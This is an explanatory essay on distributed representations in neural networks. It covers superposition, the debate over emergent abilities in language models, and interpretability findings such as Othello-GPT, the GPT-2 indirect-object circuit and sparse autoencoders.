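# Emergence and distributed structure in neural network representations

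## What is a distributed representation?

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many simple numerical units and the adjustable connections between them. Engineers choose the wiring, and an automatic procedure then adjusts the connections until the network does its task well. Nobody specifies what the network stores or where. Large networks store most of their information as distributed representations, in which each item is a pattern over many units and each unit is part of many items' patterns. A word or a fact therefore has no unit of its own, and someone who inspects the units one at a time will mostly find mixtures of items.

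This makes it hard to say what explaining such a network would involve. One could look for working parts despite the mixing, or describe what whole populations of units do together. There is also the older philosophical question of emergence, which is in what sense a whole can have organisation that its individual parts lack.

### The parts of a transformer

Large language models, the networks behind systems such as ChatGPT and Claude, are nearly all transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Its weights are the strengths of the connections between its units, and they stay fixed after training. Its activations are the units' values while the model processes a particular text. A representation is a pattern of activations, and the weights determine which patterns arise and what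 effects they have.

Processing starts from the embedding matrix, a table with one list of numbers (a vector) for each token in the vocabulary. Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, gives typical sizes of 30,000 to 130,000 tokens and 768 to 8,192 numbers per vector. A vector of d numbers is an arrow in a space of d dimensions, so it has a direction, and two vectors have an angle between them. Tokens far outnumber dimensions even at this first step, so they cannot have one dimension each.

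The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer contains a set of attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. For each token, a head scores that token and the ones before it, then brings in a mixture of their information weighted by those scores. The vector for "it" can thus pick up information about the noun that "it" stands for. Each layer also contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix of weights, applies a nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers, and multiplies by a second matrix. People usually call the intermediate numbers the neurons of a transformer.

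The heads and the MLP add their output to the vector they receive instead of overwriting it, and the running total is the residual stream. Embeddings, intermediate results and features all share this space. Guha describes the weights that act on it as a collection of probes. A weight vector w extracts information from an activation vector h through the dot product h · w = |h||w| cos θ, which is large when the two vectors point the same way and zero when they are at right angles. The nonlinear function then acts on the dot product. The simplest such function is the rectifier, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero.

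Training sets the weights. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists four ingredients: an architecture, a dataset, a task expressed as a loss (a number that is high when the predictions are bad), and a learning rule. The usual rule is gradient descent. For every weight, the computer works out how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly, then moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Training repeats the update θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t)), where θ is all the weights, L is the loss and η is the step size. The rule doesn't specify any concepts or where in the network to represent them. Researchers can record every weight, activation and gradient during training, so Simon and colleagues conclude that networks are hard to understand because they are complex, not because their workings are hidden.

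### Local and distributed codes

In the classic account, *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) define a local representation as one that uses one computing element for each entity. This is easy to read because the machine's structure mirrors that of the knowledge in it. In a distributed representation, a pattern of activity over many elements represents each entity, and each element helps to represent many entities.

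A distributed representation has more capacity than a local one. Ten on-off units can represent ten items in a local code, but they have 1,024 different patterns. Hinton and colleagues point out that distributed codes can also be more precise. If units encode the position of a dot on a plane and each covers its own small zone, accuracy grows only with the square root of the number of units. If the zones are instead large and overlapping, the dot falls into many of them at once, and the area where those zones overlap gives its position more precisely. For a feature with k continuous parameters, accuracy is proportional to n·r^(k−1), where n is the number of units and r is the radius of a zone. Doubling the radius for a feature with six parameters multiplies the accuracy by 32, even though each unit becomes less precise. This scheme, called coarse coding, works only when few features are present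 at a time, because many dots activate so many zones that different sets of dots produce the same pattern.

The second gain is generalisation. If a network learns that chimpanzees like onions, training changes the connections from the units in the chimpanzee pattern. Gorillas have a similar pattern over the same units, so the network's output for gorillas changes too, without a separate mechanism. When the items are unrelated, the same overlap causes interference.

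The third is tolerance of damage, which Hinton and colleagues tested in a simulation. They trained a network with 30 letter units, 20 middle units and 30 meaning units to link 20 three-letter words to arbitrary meanings, and it reached 99.9% accuracy. Removing any one middle unit slightly raised the error rate for several words but did not eliminate any word, and the network failed in 140 of 10,000 tests. With one middle unit per word, the same damage would have eliminated one of the 20 words. In 83 of the 140 failures, the network produced the exact meaning of another word. They also added noise to the connections of the middle units, which cut accuracy from 99.3% to 64.3%, and then retrained the network on most of the words. Performance also recovered on the words left out of retraining, because every weight contributed to every word. The network had only 80 units, so the simulation demonstrates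 the principle but provides little evidence about larger networks.

Distributed representations make individual units harder to interpret. A middle unit in that simulation helps represent many words, so its activity can at best narrow the word down to a set. Hinton and colleagues still expected networks to have separate modules for very different kinds of thing, with distributed codes inside each. They called this arrangement "local at a global scale but global at a local scale".

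### Features as directions

If single units are the wrong thing to read, researchers usually read directions in the space of activations instead. A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that a network encodes. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, a study from the AI company Anthropic and Harvard, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call a representation linear when each feature i has its own direction W_i in that space. If features 1 and 2 are active with strengths x₁ and x₂, the activation vector is x₁W₁ + x₂W₂. This format suits neural networks because a unit in the next layer can pick out a feature with a single dot product.

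The best-known evidence that directions carry meaning is arithmetic on word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Guha repeated the exercise on a language model's embeddings, excluding tokens that contained the query words. "Queen" and "girl" were both among the 40 nearest tokens, but "queen" was not the nearest, so the directions carry meaning only roughly. There is also no settled definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered several and chose to define a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They conceded that this definition is slightly circular.

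Whether individual axes mean anything depends on the part of the network. The coordinates of a residual stream have no special status, because one could rotate every vector in it, counter-rotate the weights that read from it and write to it, and leave the model's behavior unchanged. In an MLP, the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which makes features more likely to align with neurons. Some do, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several things with no evident connection.

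### Superposition

The leading explanation of polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network encodes more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026, first published in 2024), which describes the features in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, classes superposition as a subtype of distributed representation. A representation can also be distributed without superposition. For example, a network could spread ten features over ten units, with their directions at right angles so that none overlap.

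A space of n dimensions can hold only n directions at exact right angles to one another. If small deviations are acceptable, the number of available directions grows exponentially with n, but it depends heavily on the size of the deviation and is easy to overstate. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) repeats the popular claim that 100 dimensions can hold 100,000 vectors at angles of 88 to 92 degrees, which is impossible. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) gives a lower bound on the largest overlap among ν unit vectors in m dimensions, √((ν − m)/(m(ν − 1))). For 100,000 vectors in 100 dimensions, the bound is 0.1, so at least one pair must be almost 6 degrees off the perpendicular. Keeping every pair within 2 degrees requires more than 800 dimensions. Most large language models are wider than that, and the number of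 nearly perpendicular directions still grows exponentially with n.

Elhage and colleagues set out to show that a trained network would use this room. Their network compressed a vector x of n invented features to m numbers, h = Wx, and was trained to restore x as x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where b is a list of adjustable offsets. Each feature was zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. The loss was the squared error, weighted by each feature's importance.

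With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the network stored depended on sparsity. When all features were always active, it stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, as a pentagon. A control network without the rectifier did not store more features than it had dimensions at any sparsity. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) gives the same limit for linear networks in general.

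Two terms of the loss explain this. Representing one more feature lowers the loss, but any overlap between two directions raises it, because an active feature then produces a small false signal for the other. In a linear network, the second effect always outweighs the first once every dimension is in use. With a rectifier, if only one feature is active, negative false signals are set to zero and add nothing to the loss, and a slightly negative offset removes small positive ones too. Sparsity makes it common for only one feature to be active.

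With two features and one dimension, the network either ignored one feature or gave the two opposite signs, which meant it could not represent both at once. The best choice changed abruptly as sparsity and importance varied. With 400 equally important features in 30 dimensions, Elhage and colleagues found that features clustered at particular fractions of a dimension: a half for opposite pairs, two thirds for triangles, and two fifths for pentagons. They suspected that this neatness was partly peculiar to the toy model, and said it was very unclear what would carry over to real networks.

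### Three features in two units

According to Elhage and colleagues, the best arrangement for three equally important and equally sparse features in two dimensions is a triangle, with the feature directions 120 degrees apart. If these directions are unit vectors at 45, 165 and 285 degrees from the first axis, the activations of the two units, A and B, are (0.71, 0.71) for feature 1, (−0.97, 0.26) for feature 2 and (0.26, −0.97) for feature 3. The dot product of any two of these vectors is −0.5. Taking the dot product of an activation with a feature's direction, then applying the rectifier, gives the readout for that feature.

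| Active at full strength | Unit A | Unit B | Readouts of features 1, 2, 3 | After the rectifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Features 1 and 2 | −0.26 | 0.97 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| Features 1, 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one of the three features is active, the network recovers it perfectly. When two are active, the rectifier still identifies the right pair, but each appears at half its strength. When all three are active, their patterns cancel, and the network cannot distinguish this case from one where no feature is active. How much these errors matter depends on how often features are active together. If each feature is active on 10% of inputs, independently of the others, then about 90% of the inputs that contain any feature contain exactly one. If each is active on half of inputs, that share falls to 43%.

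Unit A's value is 0.71x₁ − 0.97x₂ + 0.26x₃, which mixes all three strengths. A value of zero could mean that no features are present, that feature 1 is at full strength and feature 2 at 0.73, or that feature 3 is at full strength and feature 2 at 0.27. A negative value does show that feature 2 is present, but unit A alone never gives the strength of any feature. The same holds for unit B with features 2 and 3 exchanged, so each of the three readouts needs both units.

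Whether a unit mixes features depends on where the axes lie. If the axes are rotated so that the first runs along feature 1, unit A reads out only feature 1, while unit B still mixes the other two. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains polysemantic neurons by noting that the architecture fixes the axes while training fixes the feature directions, and the two need not match. It adds that rare features are the natural candidates for superposition, whereas frequent or safety-critical ones may need cleaner directions.

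Liu and colleagues built a variant of the toy model in which features differ in frequency. They found that when all features are stored with overlaps, the loss falls in inverse proportion to the width of the network. Four families of open language models fitted this prediction, which suggests that they resemble the toy model in this respect. The argument starts from the need to fit more than 50,000 tokens into at most a few thousand dimensions, so it applies most directly to a model's input and output matrices and less to abstract features in the middle layers.

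Guha measured the angles between token embeddings in dozens of open models and found that the models fell into two groups. In one, the embeddings of unrelated tokens were close to perpendicular. In the other, made up mostly of narrower models, the average similarity was clearly positive (typically 0.1 to 0.9), which is hard to reconcile with superposition in the embeddings. Nearly all models in the second group use one matrix for both input and output, but that does not fully explain the split. Guha calls his extension from embeddings to features in general a hypothesis. More direct evidence on features comes from sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite activations as sums of a few learned directions. That evidence is only as strong as the claim that the model itself uses those directions.

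### Two ways of explaining a network

The mechanistic approach explains a model's behaviour by finding the parts that produce it and how they interact. These parts, or components, can be neurons, attention heads, features, or circuits. A circuit is a set of connected components or features that together carry out an identifiable computation.

The systems-level approach explains a model by the collective properties of many units, such as directions, geometry or the flow of information. It does not have to specify what any single unit contributes.

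Researchers using either approach can record a model's activations and intervene on them. The approaches differ in their unit of explanation, but the border between them is not sharp. A direction is a property of many units, yet a researcher who builds a circuit from feature directions treats each direction as a part. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, go further and use "mechanistic" for the whole range, from neurons and circuits to population geometry and dynamics. They hold that these objects of explanation are compatible, and that the right one for a given behaviour is a hypothesis to test.

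The narrower usage has a history in philosophy. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) hold that a mechanistic explanation identifies a system's parts, their causal interactions and the organisation through which they produce the phenomenon. In their view, a complete mathematical description of a language model would not qualify, because it would restate what the model computes without explaining why it behaves as it does in a specific context. Simon and colleagues draw a related contrast between two sciences of deep learning, comparing mechanistic interpretability to biology and their own programme, which seeks laws for coarse aggregate statistics, to physics.

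The triangle can be described in both ways. A mechanistic account describes the three directions, how an input passes through the readouts, and how the rectifier sets the two values of −0.5 to zero. A systems-level account describes how three equally spaced vectors share two dimensions, two thirds of a dimension each, however the axes are rotated. With only two units, anyone can write out both accounts in full and check one against the other. Nobody has yet written out a full mechanistic account of a residual stream with thousands of dimensions.

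## What does "emergence" mean when it is said of a neural network?

Some researchers reserve the word "emergence" for systems whose internal organisation allows a much shorter description that still predicts their behaviour. Such a description would be valuable for large networks, which nobody can yet describe unit by unit. In writing about language models, the word more often means that an ability appears abruptly as models get larger, or that a model can do something nobody trained it to do. Test scores can support a claim that an ability appeared abruptly, but they are weak evidence of whether the network's internal organisation has changed.

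Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, report that most of the roughly 100 papers in a recent survey equate emergence with the abrupt appearance of abilities. They write from the tradition of complexity science and argue that being sudden or surprising is not enough to make an ability emergent. This dispute is separate from the philosophical distinction between weak and strong emergence, which concerns whether and how a system's parts determine its properties.

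### Abilities that appear with scale

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. On a graph of score against scale, performance stays near chance up to some size and then climbs well above it. The standard example is three-digit addition by GPT-3, a family of models that OpenAI released in 2020. Models with fewer than 6 billion parameters (adjustable weights) got less than 1% of sums right, the 13-billion-parameter model got 8%, and the 175-billion-parameter model got 80% (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022, *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*).

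Over the same range, the models' average loss fell smoothly. Ganguli and colleagues see this as compatible with the jumps, because any single task is a tiny part of what a model predicts, so performance on it can change quickly while the average hardly moves. The size at which an ability jumps can also differ between models. On a broader arithmetic test, scores began to rise sharply at 13 billion parameters in GPT-3 and at 68 billion in Google's LaMDA.

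Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that such jumps come from how researchers score answers. Suppose a model gets each token of an answer right with probability p, which rises smoothly with model size. If an answer has L tokens and counts only when all of them are right, accuracy is roughly p^L, which stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. For three-token answers, per-token accuracies of about 22%, 43% and 93% give whole-answer accuracies of 1%, 8% and 80%, so steady improvement on each token can look like an ability appearing suddenly. The formula assumes that errors on different tokens are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that this is false, but say it is close enough to reproduce the shape of the published curves.

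They tested the idea on GPT-3 models with four-digit addition and two-digit multiplication. When they scored the same answers by how many tokens had to be changed to correct them, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they kept the all-or-nothing score but used many more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, two all-or-nothing metrics accounted for over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities.

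Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact-match scoring could hide gradual gains, though they did not think this explained every case. In an explainer on the dispute, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that a model that can almost do a task is often no more useful than one that cannot do it at all, so the all-or-nothing score may be the one that matters in practice. CSET also notes that Schaeffer and colleagues devised their smooth metrics after the jumps were known, so it is unclear whether anyone could have used them to predict the jumps.

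Later work found jumps that remain when the metric changes. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models by their training loss instead of their size. On two multiple-choice exams, performance began to improve only after the loss fell below a certain value. This was true for accuracy, the probability the models gave to the correct answer, and the squared error of their predicted probabilities.

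Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, offer an explanation that fits neither side. They trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, repeating the training with hundreds of random seeds (which set the starting weights and the order of the data). At many sizes the networks fell into two groups, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed. The share of networks in the successful group rose gradually with size, but the most common score jumped once that group became the larger one. The two groups remained distinct under a continuous measure of error. There was still an abrupt change at a minimum size, below which no network succeeded. This minimum was far smaller than the size at which most networks succeeded.

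Zhao and colleagues found a similar split in a language model with half a billion parameters, after resetting its last layer with 80 different seeds and retraining it on a mixture that contained 10% exam questions. In one group of runs, the model scored near 0% because it failed to answer in the multiple-choice format. In the other, it scored at least 25%, the rate for guessing. The gap reflected whether the model had learned the answer format more than what it knew about any subject.

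Researchers also disagree about how predictable abilities are in general. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18, or 39%. The other 28 include tasks with noisy, flat or falling scores as well as sudden breakthroughs, so the result is stronger evidence against predictability than for sudden abilities. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites a result more favourable to predictability, in which continuous metrics made five well-known benchmarks over 80% predictable from models trained with 0.01% of the computing power. That experiment was about choosing between training datasets, a narrower task than forecasting when a new ability will appear.

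*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all, since sharp transitions also occur in continuous metrics and in internal representations during single training runs. It considers it an open question which jumps in behaviour reflect a change in a model's internal mechanisms. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends several checks before claiming emergence. One is to separate easy questions from hard ones, because averaging over both can create an apparent threshold. Another is to look for internal measures that start to change before the visible jump.

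### Abilities nobody trained for

Researchers also call an ability emergent when a model acquires it without being trained for it. Krakauer and colleagues list claims of this kind about numerical understanding, analogies and legal reasoning. In one sense, this definition fits all of a language model's abilities because, as CSET points out, programmers do not design any of them directly.

A stricter reading is hard to apply. The training task is to predict the next token, and if the text contains worked sums, doing arithmetic is part of that task. Krakauer and colleagues note that a neural network can approximate practically any function, including addition, so training on enough text may in effect have programmed addition in. Showing that an ability is new requires ruling out memorised examples and shortcuts, and researchers outside the companies that train the models usually do not know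 what the training data contained. Krakauer and colleagues also mention a simpler explanation for some cases, which is that larger models are better at picking up a task from examples in the prompt.

"Nobody trained it for this" therefore describes how an ability relates to the network's training data. A network that stores thousands of unrelated tricks can have an ability nobody trained it for, while another can have learned a compact general method for the very task it was trained on.

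### A criterion based on shorter descriptions

Krakauer and colleagues take their own criterion from physics. A complete account of a flowing liquid would track the position and momentum of every molecule, but fluid dynamics can predict the flow from a few bulk quantities, such as mass and pressure. Replacing many detailed variables with fewer summary variables is called coarse-graining. On their account, a system shows emergence only if some coarse-graining of it gives a compressed description that still predicts its behaviour. The change that makes this possible does not have to be sudden.

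The summary must screen off the details beneath it, meaning that once the summary is known, the details add nothing to the prediction. If x is the detailed state, X = F(x) is the summary and Y is the behaviour to be predicted, the condition is P(Y | X, x) = P(Y | X). *What is emergence, after all?* (Rizi, 2025) gives a similar definition, in which F maps many detailed states to one summary state and the summary only has to work within a chosen tolerance. Rizi's example is temperature, which summarises the speeds of N molecules in a gas with a relative uncertainty of about 1/√N, or 10% for 100 molecules and practically nothing for a roomful of air.

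Even a full copy of the detailed state satisfies the equation, so a claim of emergence also has to name the summary variables and show that they are much simpler than what they replace. Rizi compares temperature to the arrival of multi-digit arithmetic in large language models. The comparison is incomplete because temperature is a known summary variable for a gas, while a curve of test scores does not identify any variable inside the model.

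Krakauer and colleagues then list five conditions and say that the term typically applies when at least some of them hold.

| Condition | What it requires | An example they discuss |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Adding more generic parts produces a new organisation with a simpler description | Molecules forming a fluid |
| Criticality | A rapid change, such as a phase transition, produces an organisation with a new description | A change in the statistics of an image network's weights |
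| Compression | The system forms a compressed representation and exploits it | A possible case is Othello-GPT |
| Novel bases | The system finds a new "alphabet" of elements for encoding regularities | Filters in the visual system that respond to a spot and its surround |
| Generalisation | What the system acquires for one task also serves others | Spatial maps in the brain that also handle non-spatial information |

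Krakauer and colleagues' example under criticality is double descent, in which some models' error on new data falls, rises and then falls again as the models grow. They do not count this pattern itself as evidence of emergence, because ordinary polynomial regression can produce it too. They are more impressed by work in progress by Guth and Ménard, who found that the peak in error coincided with a change in the network's internal organisation, specifically in how the variation in its weights was spread over different directions.

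The conditions differ in who uses the shorter description. Physicists use fluid dynamics to describe water, but the compression condition requires the system itself to compute with the summary. A short description of a network can therefore fail this condition. For example, researchers can predict a model's average loss from its size and the amount of training data, but no part of the network needs to represent either quantity. For language models, Krakauer and colleagues require more than such a prediction. The network must contain coarse-grained variables that explain a particular behaviour and screen off the weights and activations.

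They ask for internal evidence because they distinguish two kinds of system. In a "knowledge-out" system, such as a fluid or a crystal, many nearly identical parts follow simple rules and produce complex structure. In a "knowledge-in" system, such as an organism, an economy or a trained network, the structure comes from a complex environment, and adaptation adjusts each part individually. Emergence is possible in both. For example, birds in a flock each keep their distance, match their neighbours' direction and stay close to the group, and the flock as a whole steers around obstacles. But in knowledge-in systems, impressive behaviour is weak evidence of emergence, because the environment could have supplied the behaviour piece by piece. Showing emergence requires identifying both the global variable and the local mechanism that produces it.

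### The test case of Othello-GPT

Othello is a game for two players on a board of 64 squares. A player places a disc to trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. A move is legal only if it traps at least one disc, so the legal moves depend only on the current position and whose turn it is, not on how the game reached that position.

Li and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small GPT-style model, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of Othello moves. The model received neither a board nor the rules, yet it learned to predict legal moves. To find out whether it encoded the board position, they trained probes, which are small auxiliary models that read a property from the network's activations. The probes classified each square as black, white or empty. Nonlinear probes were 88 to 98% accurate, while linear probes, which can only take dot products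 with fixed directions, were 76 to 79% accurate.

A nonlinear probe can be accurate even if the model doesn't encode the board, since the probe may compute the position itself from a record of the moves. Li and colleagues therefore altered the activations until the probe read a different position, for example with one disc's colour reversed, and let the model continue. Its predictions shifted towards the moves that would be legal on the altered board. They concluded that the encoded board could control the model's behaviour "in certain situations".

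Nanda and colleagues then found a simpler code in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). The model encodes each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent. Because the players alternate, the direction for "mine" means black on one move and white on the next, so no fixed direction stands for black. Linear probes trained on the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty" worked very well, and changing the activations along the probes' directions was enough to change the predicted moves.

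A recent re-test, *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), supports this reading. It compares probes with a baseline that uses only where the players put their discs and ignores all captures. The linear probe for black and white reached about 74%, which is below the baseline, so it provides no evidence that the network computes captures. The linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" reached 99% and recovered 92% of what the captures add to the baseline. Other networks give similar results. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), Hazineh and colleagues could read the board linearly even from a single-layer model. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models on the game and found that the models learned very similar board features.

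Krakauer and colleagues accept that Othello-GPT may be a case of emergence through compression, but with two reservations. One comes from a study that described the model's board as a large "bag of heuristics". On this view, the network uses many local rules, each covering a particular pattern of squares and recent moves, rather than one general rule for captures across the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) also treats individual neurons as encoding rules, which it describes with decision trees, but it places them in a two-step procedure in which the model updates its representation of the board and then uses it to predict legal moves.

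These two accounts can both be true, because they concern different stages of the computation. A long list of local rules may compute the board, and the board may still be a compact summary for later computation. A position takes at most about 101 bits to specify (64 squares with three possible states each), while each activation vector in Othello-GPT has 512 numbers. The rules would undermine the claim of emergence only if many of them bypassed the board and computed the prediction directly from the list of moves.

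The other reservation is that there was only "weak evidence" that the board representation was causally responsible for the model's legal moves. If this means that the evidence for any causal influence is weak, it is hard to reconcile with the interventions. Researchers changed the encoded board and the predictions changed accordingly, in more than one study and with more than one method. Millière and Buckner conclude from the same experiments that the encoded board "causally determines the model's outputs".

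That wording goes too far in the other direction. The edits are good evidence that the board representation influences the output, but the criterion of Krakauer and colleagues also requires the board to screen off other information, so that little else influences the output. The evidence for that is incomplete. Li and colleagues edited the activations in several layers. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) explains that this can be necessary because the network builds the board gradually over many layers and uses it in many layers at the same time, so controlling the board may take more than one edit. If later layers can rebuild the original board from information that an edit left untouched, the board at a single layer does not screen off everything else there. A direct test would compare games that reach the same position by different moves, with the same player to move.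 If the board screens off the history inside the network, as it does in the game, the predictions should be nearly identical.

### Does the origin of the structure matter?

Krakauer and colleagues hold that if extensive training "programs" a global property into a network, that property can hardly be called emergent. They also argue that claims of emergence in language models become weaker the more information about the world is contained in language. Other authors impose no such condition. Rizi's definition requires only a map from detailed states to summary states that remains predictive. In *Emergence*, McKenzie (2025) defines emergence by novelty, meaning that the whole has a property its parts lack, and says nobody has established that emergence requires self-organisation.

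If an engineer wrote a network by hand with exactly the weights of Othello-GPT, both networks would have the same activations, predictions and responses to edits. A summary that screened off the details in one would also do so in the other, so screening off cannot depend on where the weights came from. Krakauer and colleagues are also inconsistent in treating origin as disqualifying, since their list of emergent phenomena includes flocking and visual filters, which evolution or learning produced.

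Their argument works better as a point about evidence. When the training data contain much of the structure in question, a network could perform well by storing it piece by piece, so good performance is weak evidence that the network has formed a compact summary. They describe the extreme case, in which a network has an internal variable for every variable in the world and neither produces nor needs a coarse-grained model. Such a network would fail their criterion because it had compressed nothing. Othello-GPT is far from that extreme. It was trained to predict moves, and its training never specified a board, so "programmed" describes its legal moves better than its representation of the position.

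If we drop the condition on origin, a pocket calculator also counts as emergent, because engineers build it so that the digits on the display matter and the exact voltages do not. Krakauer and colleagues respond that people rarely call engineered systems emergent, because their properties arise by design. That is a fair description of how people use the word, but it adds a fact about a system's history to a criterion that otherwise concerns prediction. It seems clearer to ask separately whether a summary screens off a trained network's details and how much of that summary its designers or its data supplied.

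## What do mechanistic methods find when they take a network apart?

For some narrow behaviours, mechanistic methods find a small set of parts that accounts for most of the behaviour. They also leave much unexplained, and changing a tool's settings changes how it divides the same network into parts. Othello-GPT was an easier case because researchers knew from the rules of the game which variable to look for. Nobody knows in advance which variables to look for in a model of ordinary text, so researchers have to find the model's parts and work out what they do at the same time.

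### From a behaviour to a circuit

*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms et al., 2026) divides the usual procedure into decomposition, description and validation. Researchers break the model into simpler parts, propose what each part does, and test the proposal. They first need a behaviour they can score.

The tests mostly use two interventions. Ablation means disabling a component to see how the output changes. The simplest way is to set its output to zero, but later parts of the model may rely on the component's average value, so many researchers substitute that average. Activation patching means copying a component's activation from a run on one input into a run on another. If the two inputs differ only in the names they mention, the change in the output shows how much that component's information about names mattered.

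The best-known early example is *Interpretability in the Wild*, by Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022). They studied how GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. They measured the gap between the two names' logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. The gap averaged 3.56, and a gap of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

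Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output with a narrow form of patching, which passes a changed value from one head to a chosen target without going through any other head. Only a few heads in the last layers directly affected the gap. Three of them, the "name movers", attended mostly to "Mary" and copied whatever name they attended to. When the researchers fed names to these heads directly, the name was among the top five predictions over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

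The name movers attend to "Mary" rather than "John" because four heads in earlier layers reduce their attention to "John", using information from still earlier heads that detect the repeated name. That information is mainly the position where "John" first appeared. Patching in a different position had at least 88% of the effect of patching the four heads themselves, while patching in a different name at the same position had less than 8%. In effect, the network finds the names, discards the one that occurs twice, and writes the one that is left.

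The full circuit has 26 heads. With every other head replaced by its average output, it kept 87% of the gap between the names. Knowing the circuit also helped Wang and colleagues find a way to fool the model by repeating both names. On such sentences, GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra mention of "John" alone did no harm. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have found these sentences without knowing the circuit.

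The circuit explains less than the 87% suggests. The averages came from sentences with the same grammar but different names, so they preserved the information that a name should come next. The MLPs also stayed in place throughout. The 26 heads therefore explain why the model ranks "Mary" above "John" much better than they explain why it predicts a name at all. The model gave the right name an average probability of only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which uses the same task to study the model's mistakes, reports an accuracy of 79.7%. Wang and colleagues found that the model ranked the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of cases, but that comparison ignores every other word in the vocabulary.

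### Sparse autoencoders

An attention head is a large unit that can do unrelated jobs in different texts, and most neurons are polysemantic. If superposition is the reason, the natural units are directions. The standard tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder, which learns a large dictionary of directions.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give the general form. An encoder turns an activation vector x into a longer list of numbers f, and a decoder turns the list back into an approximation x̂:

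f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc), x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is one direction in the dictionary, or one entry, and the matching number in f says how strongly it is active. The function σ makes these numbers non-negative and sets most of them to zero. Training minimises the loss

‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

The first term is the reconstruction error, which is small when the decoder restores the activations accurately. Minimising this term alone would not favour one set of directions over another, since a large enough dictionary can copy the activations in countless ways. The second term penalises using many entries at once, for example by adding up all the numbers in f, and would switch every entry off if it were the only term. The coefficient λ sets the balance between the two. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the k largest numbers.

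Researchers using this method assume that any one text involves only a few of the many features a model can encode. The loss has no term for meaning, so they interpret an entry by looking at the texts that activate it most, or by having a language model describe those texts.

Leask and colleagues trained eight autoencoders of this kind on one layer of GPT-2 small, whose activations have 768 dimensions. The last column below shows how much of the model's predictive performance remains when the reconstruction replaces the real activations. Zero means the reconstruction does no better than wiping out the activations, and one means no loss.

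| Entries in the dictionary | Average number active | Squared error | Performance retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | 0.915 |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 | 0.955 |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 | 0.971 |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 | 0.978 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 0.980 |

About 40 dictionary entries out of tens of thousands are enough to restore most of what matters for prediction, which is strong evidence that the activations have sparse structure. But a dictionary 128 times as large removes only 58% of the error, and the last doubling in size barely reduces it.

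### Why the dictionary is not unique

Many researchers hoped that a large enough dictionary would contain the network's true features. Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no unit breaks down into smaller ones. An earlier finding that one broad entry often splits into several narrower ones as a dictionary grows had already cast doubt on this hope. For example, an entry for text in the base64 encoding became separate entries for letters, digits and encoded ASCII.

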